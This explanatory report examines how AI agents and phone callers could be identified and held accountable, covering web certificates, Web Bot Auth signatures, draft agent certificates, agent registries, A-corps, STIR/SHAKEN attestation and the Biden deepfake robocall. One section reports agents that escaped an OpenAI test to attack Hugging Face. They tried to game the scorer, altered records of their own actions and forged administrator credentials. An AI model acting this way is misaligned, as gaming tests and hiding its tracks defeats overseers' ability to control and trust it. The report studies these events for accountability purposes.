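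Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it sets rules for its competitors. There is no clear sign that it has removed any of them for commercial reasons. Browser makers publish their policies, and authorities have to explain their failures in a public database, which gives outsiders far more to examine than Mastercard's private procedure does.

Governments have tried to get a share of browser makers' power to decide which certificate authorities to trust. In 2019 Kazakhstan told internet users to install a government root certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate in their browsers, which protected users from their own government.

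In the European Union, Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, in force since May 2024, requires browsers to recognise certificates that name a website's owner and to display that name. Supervisors in EU member states oversee the authorities that issue these certificates. In November 2023, hundreds of security researchers warned in an open letter that a government could use such an authority to intercept traffic, and that browsers would be unable to remove the authority from their trusted lists.

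Supporters reasonably wanted visitors to know who is behind a website, which ordinary certificates don't show. Elected lawmakers also have a better claim to decide such matters than four browser makers. The final text met part of the objection, because its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure domains and encrypt traffic. They could therefore display an owner's name from one certificate and rely on another for encryption.

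A browser maker may also take precautions if it has well-founded concerns about the security of particular certificates. It must notify the authorities, and a national supervisor can later ask it to lift them. This would probably allow a quick response to a breach like DigiNotar's, but removing a certificate authority like Entrust, whose failures were mostly procedural, could be harder.

### Why agents can't simply use web certificates

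An agent that visits a website is a client, the computer that starts the connection, and clients don't normally need certificates. A joinery's agent, for example, needs one to publish a page for quotes but not to order timber from someone else's site. The certificate system therefore covers nearly all websites but usually not the agents that visit them.

Until recently, many public web certificates could identify clients as well as servers, but browser rules are ending this. Under Google's policy, website certificates issued on or after 15 March 2027 by authorities on Chrome's list may identify only servers. Google had earlier planned to apply this rule from June 2026.

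The rule is Chrome's, not the whole industry's. Mozilla still lets intermediate certificates cover both uses, according to *Discussion Period Begins*, a notice to CA/Browser Forum members. Chrome's policy also lets authorities issue client certificates from a separate hierarchy with its own roots. But few authorities can risk losing Chrome's trust, and some stopped combining the two uses early. Let's Encrypt (2025) cites Chrome's rule as its reason for ending client certificates, which it did on 8 July 2026.

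Google had a good reason to separate the two. Unmitigated Risk's *The WebPKI and Client Authentication Are at a Crossroads* describes how payment terminals once relied on the same roots as websites. Because the terminals were hard to update, they delayed the web's retirement of SHA-1, an unsafe method for making signatures, for years. Millions of neglected agents could delay security changes in the same way.

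A company can run a private certificate authority for its own agents and those of known partners. For example, a joinery and its regular sawmill could each install the other's root certificate. This doesn't work for strangers, because nobody can install a root certificate in advance for every business an agent might meet.

Banks and their partners can also use X9, a separate certificate hierarchy under a financial standards body. DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) says that Chrome's team recommended X9 as an alternative, though DigiCert sells X9 certificates. In March 2026, members of the CA/Browser Forum began asking for examples of who needs public client certificates, and Unmitigated Risk called the resulting list "thin".

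Even a client certificate for agents would prove only that its holder controls a domain name. It could show a sawmill that an agent belongs to the joinery's domain, but not that the owner had approved the order. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want certificates that lead to an identifiable human owner. Checking this would cost much more than looking for a code on a website.

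## Credentials that tie an agent to a responsible person

A website certificate proves control of a domain name, but a business that an agent has cheated needs the name of someone to hold responsible. Several groups are designing credentials for agents, mostly using the same kinds of keys and signatures that secure websites, but they don't all define an agent's identity the same way.

### Three meanings of "agent identity"

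A credential can identify the software that is acting, meaning the model with its instructions and tools. It can also identify one running copy of that software, such as a process that started on a particular server at 9:04 a.m., or the principal responsible for it.

Suppose the joinery's agent makes 1,000 copies of itself to ask 1,000 sawmills for prices. Later it splits into two versions with different instructions, and then one of them merges with a freight company's agent.

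| Credential identifies | 1,000 copies | Split into two versions | Merger with another firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | One identity for all copies | Two identities, if the credential covers instructions as well as the model | A new identity with no automatic link to the old ones |
| The running copy | 1,000 identities, some lasting only seconds | A separate identity for every copy of each version | The old identities end and a new one begins |
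| The principal | The joinery answers for all of them | The joinery answers for both | The joinery, the freight company or both, depending on their contract |

The link to a principal survives best when an agent is copied. It also takes the least work to check, because one check on the joinery's owner can cover every copy. But an investigator would still need to know which copy misbehaved to find the right logs. They would also need to know which software it was running to find out whether other customers' agents have the same fault.

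The name of an agent's software is, by itself, weak evidence of who is responsible for the agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose AI agents improve its internet connection by quietly using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain an agent calling itself a particular build of Claude, but any of several users and companies could have been behind it. Arbel and colleagues call linking an agent to a human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity, which is harder, means sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable goals so that the law can penalise the agent itself.

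Banks may need a record that identifies both an agent's software and who is responsible for it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for each deployed agent, listing its model version, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner at a given time. A new model or tool can invalidate the record, so somebody has to keep it current. That will be a lot of work at a bank like BNY, which says 20,000 of its employees are building agents.

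### Signed web requests

Websites currently recognise automated visitors by their internet addresses or by a name that each visitor sends. Anyone can copy the name, and an agent on a rented server uses an address that belongs to the cloud provider. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare and Google engineers are writing, replaces both with a signature.

1. *Publish a key.* The agent's developer creates a key pair and puts the public key on its own website.
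2. *Sign the request.* The agent signs each request it sends. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and the web address of the developer's key, and it has an expiry time.
3. *Check the signature.* The site, or a network company working for it, fetches the public key and uses it to verify the signature.
4. *Choose a response.* The site decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

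The signature proves little about who is responsible for an agent. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), it shows only that the signer holds a key published at a certain web address. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this because it is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

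Meunier and Major also warn against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. The joinery's agent would therefore probably sign with the app publisher's key, so a sawmill could tell which company's software had sent an order but not which customer it was for.

The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The developer can remove the key from its website, but sites that have saved a copy will keep accepting it until they refresh that copy. Short expiry times limit the damage from a copied signature but not from a stolen key, because the thief can use the key to sign new requests. Cloudflare recommends an expiry time of about one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol.

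Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, but an individual's draft has no official standing. In September 2026, Web Bot Auth became a working-group draft, which means that a group within the IETF has agreed to develop it. It still needs further review and approval before it can be published as a standard. The group had originally planned to send its specifications for approval by the end of April, so it is well behind schedule.

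### Draft certificates for agents

A certificate could hold much more information than a signed request. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding a block of data about the agent to the ordinary certificate format. The block would name the organisation that owns the agent, list what the agent may do and give it a trust level from 0 to 4. An agent would need level 3 to make payments, for example. The certificate could also limit how many times authority can pass from one agent to another, and include the address of a "kill switch" for stopping the agent.

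Two details of the design could cause trouble. The new block is "non-critical", so software that doesn't recognise it will ignore it and still accept the certificate. This makes the certificates easy to introduce, but an old payment program might not detect that an agent has no permission to pay. If the kill switch's address is unreachable, the agent's platform must treat the agent as revoked, so an attacker who knocked that address offline could stop every agent that depends on it.

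Sharif's earlier draft, *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (2026), proposed certificates that last one hour by default and public logs of every certificate issued. If the joinery's agent delegated work to a second agent, the second certificate would contain a fingerprint of the first and could grant only narrower powers. An investigator could use these fingerprints to trace the chain back to the first certificate. However, the field for the human principal is optional, so the chain might not identify anyone.

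The earlier draft would also give each agent a trust score out of 100 that falls over time unless other parties report good behaviour. At the typical rate of two points an hour, a score of 80 on Friday evening would fall to zero by Monday morning. The joinery's agent, which is idle at weekends, would therefore start each week untrusted.

Both are individual drafts, and the earlier one was due to expire on 10 October 2026. Some companies haven't waited for a standard. Sharif cites a survey by the identity company HID Global in which 16% of enterprises said they were already issuing certificates to agents. Without a common format, a sawmill's software may be unable to interpret the joinery's certificate.

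### Identity systems inside companies

Companies can solve more of the problem for the agents they run themselves, because they control both the agents and the systems that check them. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a commercial system for managing a company's agents, requires a human sponsor for each agent. Colleagues can ask the sponsor about anything odd the agent does, and a copy of the agent can keep the same sponsor.

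Other tools identify running copies of an agent. SPIFFE, a standard for software in data centres, gives each process a short-lived credential after checking where and how it is running. Otsuka and colleagues judged only SPIFFE ready for production among the protocols they reviewed, but they point out that it authenticates only the container the software runs in.

Many companies don't use such tools. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, the log shows that one of them deleted a file but not which one.

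A sponsor is also of limited use to outsiders. A sawmill has no right to search the joinery's staff directory, and a sponsor's name in it doesn't settle who is liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the broader point that current protocols can establish that somebody technically authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave permission had the authority to do so.

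### The August 2026 registry proposal

A registry could provide the link that is missing when the parties are strangers. On 8 and 9 August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met at a workshop hosted by Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety. Hadfield and colleagues describe the resulting design.

An agent would register with an independent organisation, which would hold a profile listing the agent's principal, its underlying models, the tests those models had undergone and what the agent was authorised to do. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive parts of the profile in escrow and disclose them only through due process of law. The agent would use a different pseudonym with each party it dealt with, so if it were buying timber for a joinery, two sawmills couldn't combine their records to work out how much the joinery was buying.

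Suppose a dishonest buyer's agent orders $30,000 of oak beams, sends the sawmill a forged payment confirmation and has the beams collected. The proposal doesn't specify the legal procedure, but the case might go like this.

1. *Register the agent.* Before the fraud, the buyer's agent registers, and the registry records the buyer as its principal.
2. *Use a pseudonym.* The agent gives the sawmill an identifier that it uses with nobody else.
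3. *Check and save it.* The sawmill confirms with the registry that the identifier is valid, perhaps asks how much the agent may spend, and saves the identifier with the order.
4. *Report the fraud.* When the payment fails to arrive, the sawmill takes the identifier and its evidence to the police or a court.
5. *Open the record.* A court orders the escrow holder to disclose the principal behind the identifier.
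6. *Pursue the buyer.* The sawmill sues the named person, or prosecutors bring charges.

The process depends heavily on the first and third steps. Hadfield and colleagues don't specify how thoroughly a registry should check principals. If the registry accepted a shell company without identifying its owner, the court order would reveal only the company's name. Checking agents would also be optional for the other party, so a busy sawmill could skip it and have no identifier to give the police.

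The pseudonyms also make repeated fraud harder to detect. If the buyer cheated 100 sawmills out of $300 each, every victim would see a different identifier and a loss too small to justify a lawsuit. Only the registry could tell that all the identifiers belonged to one principal. It would therefore need to collect complaints and have the power to act on a pattern, for example by suspending the principal's agents or alerting the police.

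Because the scheme is voluntary, it could start quickly, but people planning fraud would have little reason to join. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses a stronger version in which registration would be a condition of taking part in the economy. This would increase the registry's reach but also make a wrongful refusal far more damaging.

### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose giving agents a corporate form. Their "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official act would require the company's digital certificate, which the owner would hand to a managing AI. That AI could then give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $500 on timber.

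This is a neat way to handle copied agents. If 1,000 copies use the A-corp's certificate, one company is responsible for everything they do, and a sawmill doesn't have to work out how many agents there are.

The main argument for A-corps is that they would give their AI managers a reason to obey the law and to keep the certificate away from agents with different goals. An agent needs money and compute to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that loses a lawsuit has less of both. A-corps that chose their agents badly would lose their resources and disappear. Punishing only human owners works poorly when an owner has taken reasonable care and still couldn't have predicted what the agent would do.

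The threat of a lawsuit deters an A-corp only if the company has enough money to lose. One with $10,000 that could make $1 million from fraud has little to lose, and its manager, unlike a human director, can't go to prison. The argument also depends on agents pursuing stable goals over long periods, which today's agents may not do. Hadfield and colleagues add that owners might use such companies to shift liability onto an agent, and that existing law on negligence, property and corporations can hold people accountable without granting AI any rights.

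The law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners. Arbel and colleagues cite the Corporate Transparency Act as a model, but the US government has since exempted domestic companies from the act's ownership register. Until Congress or a state created a similar register, an A-corp's owners could be as hard to trace as those of an ordinary shell company.

President Javier Milei has proposed legal personhood for companies of this kind in a bill before Argentina's Congress, and Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. Neither had become law when Hadfield and colleagues described them in late August. Delaware's decision would matter far beyond the state because so many American companies register there.

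### Who signs and who checks

Websites that already use a large network company can verify agents without much work. Cloudflare checks Web Bot Auth signatures before requests reach its customers' sites. Akamai does the same and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified agent, according to its *The new reality of automated traffic*. Sites outside these networks can check signatures with free software, but they have to install and maintain it.

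OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and shopping agents that follow Visa's protocol sign their requests. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* refers to "a growing list of major crawlers" that also sign. Most of these agents and crawlers belong to well-known companies that benefit when sites recognise them.

Nobody appears to publish the share of agent traffic that is signed. Meunier and Major say only that most web requests carry no signature. A figure for all AI traffic would be misleading, because crawlers that collect training data account for 67.5% of it, according to Human Security data reported in Fortune (2026). If all of those crawlers signed their requests and no other AI system did, about two-thirds of AI traffic would be signed, but none of the signed requests would come from purchasing agents.

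The US government is at an early stage on agent identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper that outlines five areas of work but gives no instructions for building anything. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. An April review by Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity.

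### Would a credential have helped Hugging Face?

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test case for these credentials because the company initially did not know who was responsible. OpenAI had been testing models on a set of hacking problems, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the groups identified 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

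| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 | The agents carry out the main part of the attack |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool detects unusual activity on OpenAI's systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach |
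| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", or temporary computing environments. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but still couldn't identify the model, let alone the principal.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the attack through ordinary detective work, which depended on both companies being willing to share evidence. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

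A credential that the agents presented voluntarily would probably have made little difference. OpenAI hadn't meant them to have open internet access, so it would have had no reason to give them a key for signing web requests. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing, including by altering records of their own actions, so they would have been unlikely to attach an honest identifier to a break-in.

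OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another. If those accounts had been tied to registered identities, investigators might have traced the activity first to the accounts' innocent owners.

Hugging Face could have required a signature from every automated visitor. That might have slowed the agents down, but it would also have shut out many legitimate programs that download models and datasets from the site.

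Better identification inside OpenAI looks more promising. If OpenAI had kept a reliable record of which running copy sent each outgoing request, it could have searched that record as soon as Hugging Face announced the breach, and perhaps found the source on 16 July instead of 20 July. Good monitoring of that record might have raised an alarm during the attack. But the agents obtained a signing key, forged administrator credentials and created 22 administrator accounts on OpenAI's systems, so the record would have had to be kept somewhere they couldn't reach.

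A registry could have identified OpenAI as the principal sooner, but knowing the principal doesn't settle who was at fault. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over this and other alleged attacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

### Unsigned agents, human disguises and stolen keys

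Most evasion requires much less skill than the Hugging Face attack, because an agent can just leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, and a site that blocked all unsigned requests would block nearly everyone.

An agent can also pass as a human user. If the joinery's owner lets an agent operate her own browser, the agent uses her internet address and the accounts she is logged into, so the sawmill sees a regular customer. This is usually harmless, and she is easy to find if something goes wrong. But if someone runs an agent on a stolen account, its actions appear to come from the account's owner.

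Hadfield and colleagues would match the credential requirement to the risk. An agent could read a web page without identification but would need it to open a bank account, rent AI chips or order the synthesis of biological materials. This limit is sensible because banks already check their customers, so an agent's credential could build on that check instead of requiring a new one for the whole web.

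Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because a valid signature makes a thief look more trustworthy than someone with no signature. Certificates that expire after an hour would help if the thief can't also get into the system that issues new ones. In the OpenAI incident, agents from a different model recovered signing material left over from the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential for themselves.

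### Who decides which agents may enter?

A Cloudflare engineer co-wrote the Web Bot Auth protocol, and the company checks signatures for the many sites that use its network. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft Cloudflare staff are writing with Amazon, describes a registry of signed agents but has not been adopted as a standard. Each site can set its own policy, but many will probably keep the settings their network company recommends. If Cloudflare and Akamai both classed a new developer as suspicious, much of the web could be closed to its agents.

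This power has technical limits, because a developer publishes its own key and needs no company's permission to sign, and any site can verify the signature itself. The danger would grow if sites began to accept only agents on one company's list. That company could favour its own products or partners, as card networks could with their registries of shopping agents. Published admission rules and appeals to an outside body would help here too.

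Registries could also end up recording what people do. Each time a sawmill looks up the joinery's agent, the registry's operator can see that the two are doing business. Escrow shows the sawmill only a pseudonym in place of the principal's name, but it doesn't stop the operator from logging these queries, and the log could be demanded by a government or stolen. Web Bot Auth has a milder version of the problem, since a developer can see which sites fetch its keys. Meunier and Major advise developers not to log personal information from those requests.

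*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an individual draft from July 2026, describes a more private alternative. The system would let a website separate wanted from unwanted agents and limit how many requests they make, without linking any request to a particular sender. This may be enough for a site that only wants to avoid being overwhelmed by traffic. It would not help the sawmill with the missing oak beams, because there would be no name for a court to disclose.

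## Telephone caller identity and AI voice calls

Since June 2021, most American phone companies have had to digitally sign their customers' calls using STIR/SHAKEN, a system named after two sets of technical standards. Congress wanted to stop spoofing, in which callers display a number that isn't theirs, often a bank's or a government office's. Websites, by contrast, rarely require visiting AI agents to sign their requests.

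### How a phone company signs a call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American phone companies. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, a call from the joinery's agent to a sawmill would go through four steps.

1. *Choose a level.* The joinery's phone company decides how much it knows about the caller and the number.
2. *Sign the call.* It puts the number, its own name and the level into a signed record, which it attaches to the message that sets up the call.
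3. *Pass the record on.* The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. *Verify it.* The sawmill's phone company checks the signature with the signer's public key. It can then use the level to help decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it as suspicious.

The signing company has three levels to choose from.

| Level | What the phone company asserts | Example |
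|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use the number | The joinery calls from a number that the company assigned to it |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the right to the number | The joinery displays a number from another phone company |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller | The call arrives from abroad |

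To sign calls, a phone company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. A governance body sets the conditions for getting and losing one. The certificate names the phone company, and the signed record contains the caller's number but not the caller's name. The recipient therefore has to trust that a phone company they have probably never dealt with checked the caller properly.

### Links that lose the signature

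The signed record fits only into the set-up message of a call that uses internet technology. Older circuits use a signalling system with no place for it, so if one carrier in the middle hands the call over on an older circuit, the record is lost and the sawmill's phone company receives an unsigned call.

Large carriers have mostly solved this problem among themselves. TNS (2025), which sells call analysis to carriers, reports that 86% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2024. Between other carriers, the signed share fell by nearly 25% that year, and TNS found that robocallers, who place automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice, were exploiting these carriers' older circuits. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) suggests that some companies may route calls over older links to hide that they signed them. TransNexus sells call-signing software,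 so it has an interest in wider signing, but the motive is plausible because a signature makes a call easier to trace.

Carriers have had little legal pressure to replace these circuits. The federal rule, as it stood in August 2026, lets a company either upgrade its network or keep proof that it is working on another way to authenticate calls (eCFR, *Caller ID authentication in non-IP networks*). The FCC (2025) proposed a stricter rule that would give carriers two years to finish moving to internet technology or start authenticating calls on their older lines (*FCC Rulemaking Targets the Non-IP Caller ID Authentication Gap*, a law firm's summary). One method under discussion sends the signed record separately over the internet, so that the receiving company can match it to the call.

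### Tracing a call back through the carriers

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that belongs to the trade association USTelecom, looks for the source of suspicious calls. It asks the company that delivered the call which carrier handed it over, then asks that carrier the same question, and so on until it reaches the company that first accepted the call and can name the customer. If the call still carries its signature, that can shorten the search. Carriers must answer within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

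A phone company that ignores these requests can lose the ability to pass calls to other carriers. Every phone company has to file in a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, and other carriers may accept calls only from companies whose filings appear there (FCC, 2026). On 13 November 2026, the FCC cut off eight companies that had repeatedly failed to answer and gave other carriers two days to stop taking their traffic.

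Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* that more than 1,400 companies have been removed from the database since January 2025. For comparison, the database had 10,872 filings in April 2026. The FCC removed over 1,200 of those companies in one batch in August 2025 because of deficient filings, so the total is a better measure of bad paperwork than of fraud.

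Illegal calls seem to come through a few companies. The phone company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Other carriers could refuse traffic from these companies without waiting for the regulator, but they earn money from it. According to consumer advocates, other carriers kept accepting scam calls from one company, SK Teleco, even after learning from repeated tracebacks where the calls came from.

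### The imitation of President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election". The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls in about three days.

Kramer wrote the script, and an acquaintance made the recording for $150 with software from the AI company ElevenLabs. Kramer wanted to display a local number because people are more likely to answer one. He found one in a campaign finance filing. It belonged to the treasurer of a group encouraging people to vote for Biden, and the treasurer knew nothing about the calls. Voice Broadcasting then placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation.

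Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of those calls onto the public network and gave every one an A, although neither Life nor Kramer had any right to the number. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traces the mistake to a one-page form from 2021, in which Life certified that it would identify its customers and verify their numbers. Lingo first told investigators that a switch had signed the calls by accident, then defended the form as sufficient. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo later added that it had researched Life in the past and had 16 years of experience with Life's traffic.

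The signatures were technically valid, so the voters' phone companies could not have discovered the false statement in them by checking. Lingo knew its customer, Life, but not Life's customer, and it accepted Life's promise in place of evidence about the number. The false A also made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged than a correct B would have.

Tracing worked much better. By 31 January the traceback group had identified Lingo, which named Life, and Life's records led to Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. That was fast for an investigation, but it was more than a week after the primary. The tracing also relied on American companies that kept records and answered subpoenas. Kramer admitted that he was responsible.

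The regulator proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to a compliance plan. The next month the regulator fined Kramer $6 million for spoofing.

Kramer told the Associated Press he won't pay (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). In June 2025 the jury acquitted him of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. He had testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it, and that the message never gave Biden's name.

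Kramer did lose a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. After he failed to appear in federal court, the court entered a default judgment against him, awarded the voters damages and permanently barred him from similar campaigns. Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting had already settled. Kramer was easy to identify, but eighteen months of proceedings resulted in no prison sentence and a fine that he refuses to pay.

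### AI voices under robocall law

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that the limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 cover voices generated by AI. The ruling only puts AI robocalls under the same restrictions as calls with other artificial voices, according to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's alert, although many headlines announced that they were now illegal. A telemarketer needs the recipient's written consent in advance. The requirement applies even if a live person is controlling the AI voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

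The regulator didn't use this law against Kramer or Lingo. Its case against Kramer was based on the separate ban on deceptive caller ID, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024). The League's lawsuit did use robocall law, and the court found that Kramer had broken it.

The restrictions should have little effect on the joinery. A call about a late delivery isn't telemarketing, and the sawmill probably consented to such calls when it gave the joinery its number. An agent that called 500 unfamiliar sawmill owners on their mobiles to offer them shelving would be much more likely to break the restrictions.

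A person who has consented to a call may still not realise that the caller is a machine. In September 2024 the FCC (2024) published a proposal to define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them, including at the start of each call. There is no sign that it has adopted or withdrawn the proposal. Disclosure would be little burden to an honest business, and the sawmill would learn that the caller is a machine, which no attestation shows. The requirement would not have stopped Kramer, because his plan depended on deceiving people.

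### How much an attestation is worth

Signing has become more common over the past year. The share of calls that still had a signature when they reached the receiving company was 38.0%, an 18-month low, in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). It was 54.8%, the highest TransNexus has recorded, in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The data come from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus' products, so the national figure may differ.

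The table uses the August 2026 data. Its last column, calculated from the other two, shows each level's share of the robocalls that arrived with one of the three levels.

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level | Share of signed robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

A call with an A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as a call with a C, so the level carries some information. But so many calls have an A that they still made up a large share of signed robocalls. The levels add up to only 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus doesn't explain the gap between that and 54.8%. It also doesn't report what share of all robocalls are signed. If its overall robocall rate of 3.2% includes unsigned calls, the other figures imply that about 43% of robocalls arrived with one of the three levels.

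Many robocalls are lawful, such as a dentist's appointment reminders, but the figures for illegal ones are worse. Numeracle, which verifies businesses that make calls, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A-level attestation. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation, and every A was false because the callers had no right to those numbers.

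Small carriers are the main offenders, but large carriers also give A-level attestation, the highest level, to calls from invalid numbers. According to TNS data from the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers did so for about 8% of these calls, compared with 57% at other carriers.

A low level can also hurt honest callers. Convo, which provides phone relay services for Deaf people, warned that its users' calls might get a C and that other companies might then block them or mark them as spam. Blocking every call without an A would stop some fraud but also block people whose phone company knows too little about them.

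### New checks on customers and carriers

American phone companies already have a general duty to know their customers and keep them from making illegal calls. In April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on more specific rules for identifying customers and for verifying, keeping and rechecking their details. It had earlier proposed that if a phone company shows people that a call has an A rating, the highest level of caller ID authentication, it should also show them the caller's verified identity. A sawmill that gets a call from a joinery might then see the joinery's name instead of an unfamiliar number.

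The May 2026 proposals focus on carriers. Before accepting another company's traffic, a carrier would have to collect details of that company's finances, its beneficial owners and everyone with a stake of at least 10%, compared with 25% in the proposed checks on cloud customers. Carriers would also have to refuse unsigned internet calls and meet stricter requirements before giving a call an A-level attestation.

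The FCC argues that checking carriers is more practical than imposing equally strict checks on customers. The United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024, or about 43,000 for each company in the database. Having far fewer companies to check should keep the added cost down. However, each carrier would have to establish ownership largely for itself, because the federal ownership register no longer covers domestic companies. Checks on Lingo's owners also would not have revealed Kramer, so carriers would still need to ask better questions about callers.

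In July 2026 the regulator also proposed tighter entry to the database. On 19 November it adopted rules on who can get phone numbers. Internet phone companies must now make new national security certifications before they get direct access to American numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the vote also barred several Chinese telecom firms from such access, to prevent espionage as well as scams. Espionage is a legitimate concern, but a system Congress created to authenticate caller ID is gradually becoming a way to decide which countries' companies may use the network.

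### Registering SIM cards

Many governments require identity checks earlier, when people buy a SIM card, the chip that links a phone to a subscriber's account. By 2021 more than 150 countries required buyers of prepaid cards to register with identification, according to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, though the United States and Britain did not.

There is little evidence that registration reduces crime. A 2016 GSMA review found no empirical proof of a direct effect. The GSMA's members have to pay for registration, so they have a reason to doubt its value, but governments have produced little evidence that it works. Mexico began a national register in 2009 to combat kidnapping and telephone extortion, and repealed it about three years later after concluding that it had not helped. Such before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence, because crime might have risen faster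 without the register.

Criminals can get around SIM registration by using SIM cards in other people's names. They pay a stand-in to register, use stolen documents, or buy already registered cards. A SIM farm does this on a large scale, using racks of devices that together hold hundreds or thousands of cards to make calls or send messages. In October 2025, police in Latvia shut down an operation with 1,200 devices and 40,000 active cards. Europol said that the numbers were registered to people from more than 80 countries and that customers had used the service to create over 49 million fake online accounts.

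SIM farms also weaken call attestation. Their calls display real numbers that belong to their SIM cards, so a phone company could follow the rules and still give the calls A-level attestation. TNS names this kind of fraud as one reason to trust A-level calls less.

Registration is more useful to a government that wants to watch its own citizens, who mostly register under their real names. Human Rights Watch reported in 2014 that Ethiopian security officials had almost unrestricted access to the call records of the state phone company, then the country's only operator. Interrogators played detainees recordings of their own calls. A government can listen to calls without a register, but with one it can also look up who a number belongs to. This is a case of capture, and better enforcement of registration would make it worse.

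### What a phone number reveals about an agent

A phone number identifies a subscriber. Even a correct A-level attestation on a call from the joinery's own line wouldn't show which copy of its AI agent was speaking or whether the owner had approved the call.

If the app's publisher places the calls through its own account, the phone company and the AI company behind the agent may both know only the publisher, not the user. The May 2026 proposals would require the company that serves the user directly to choose the attestation level. Whether this requirement would cover the publisher probably depends on whether the publisher counts as a reseller of phone service.

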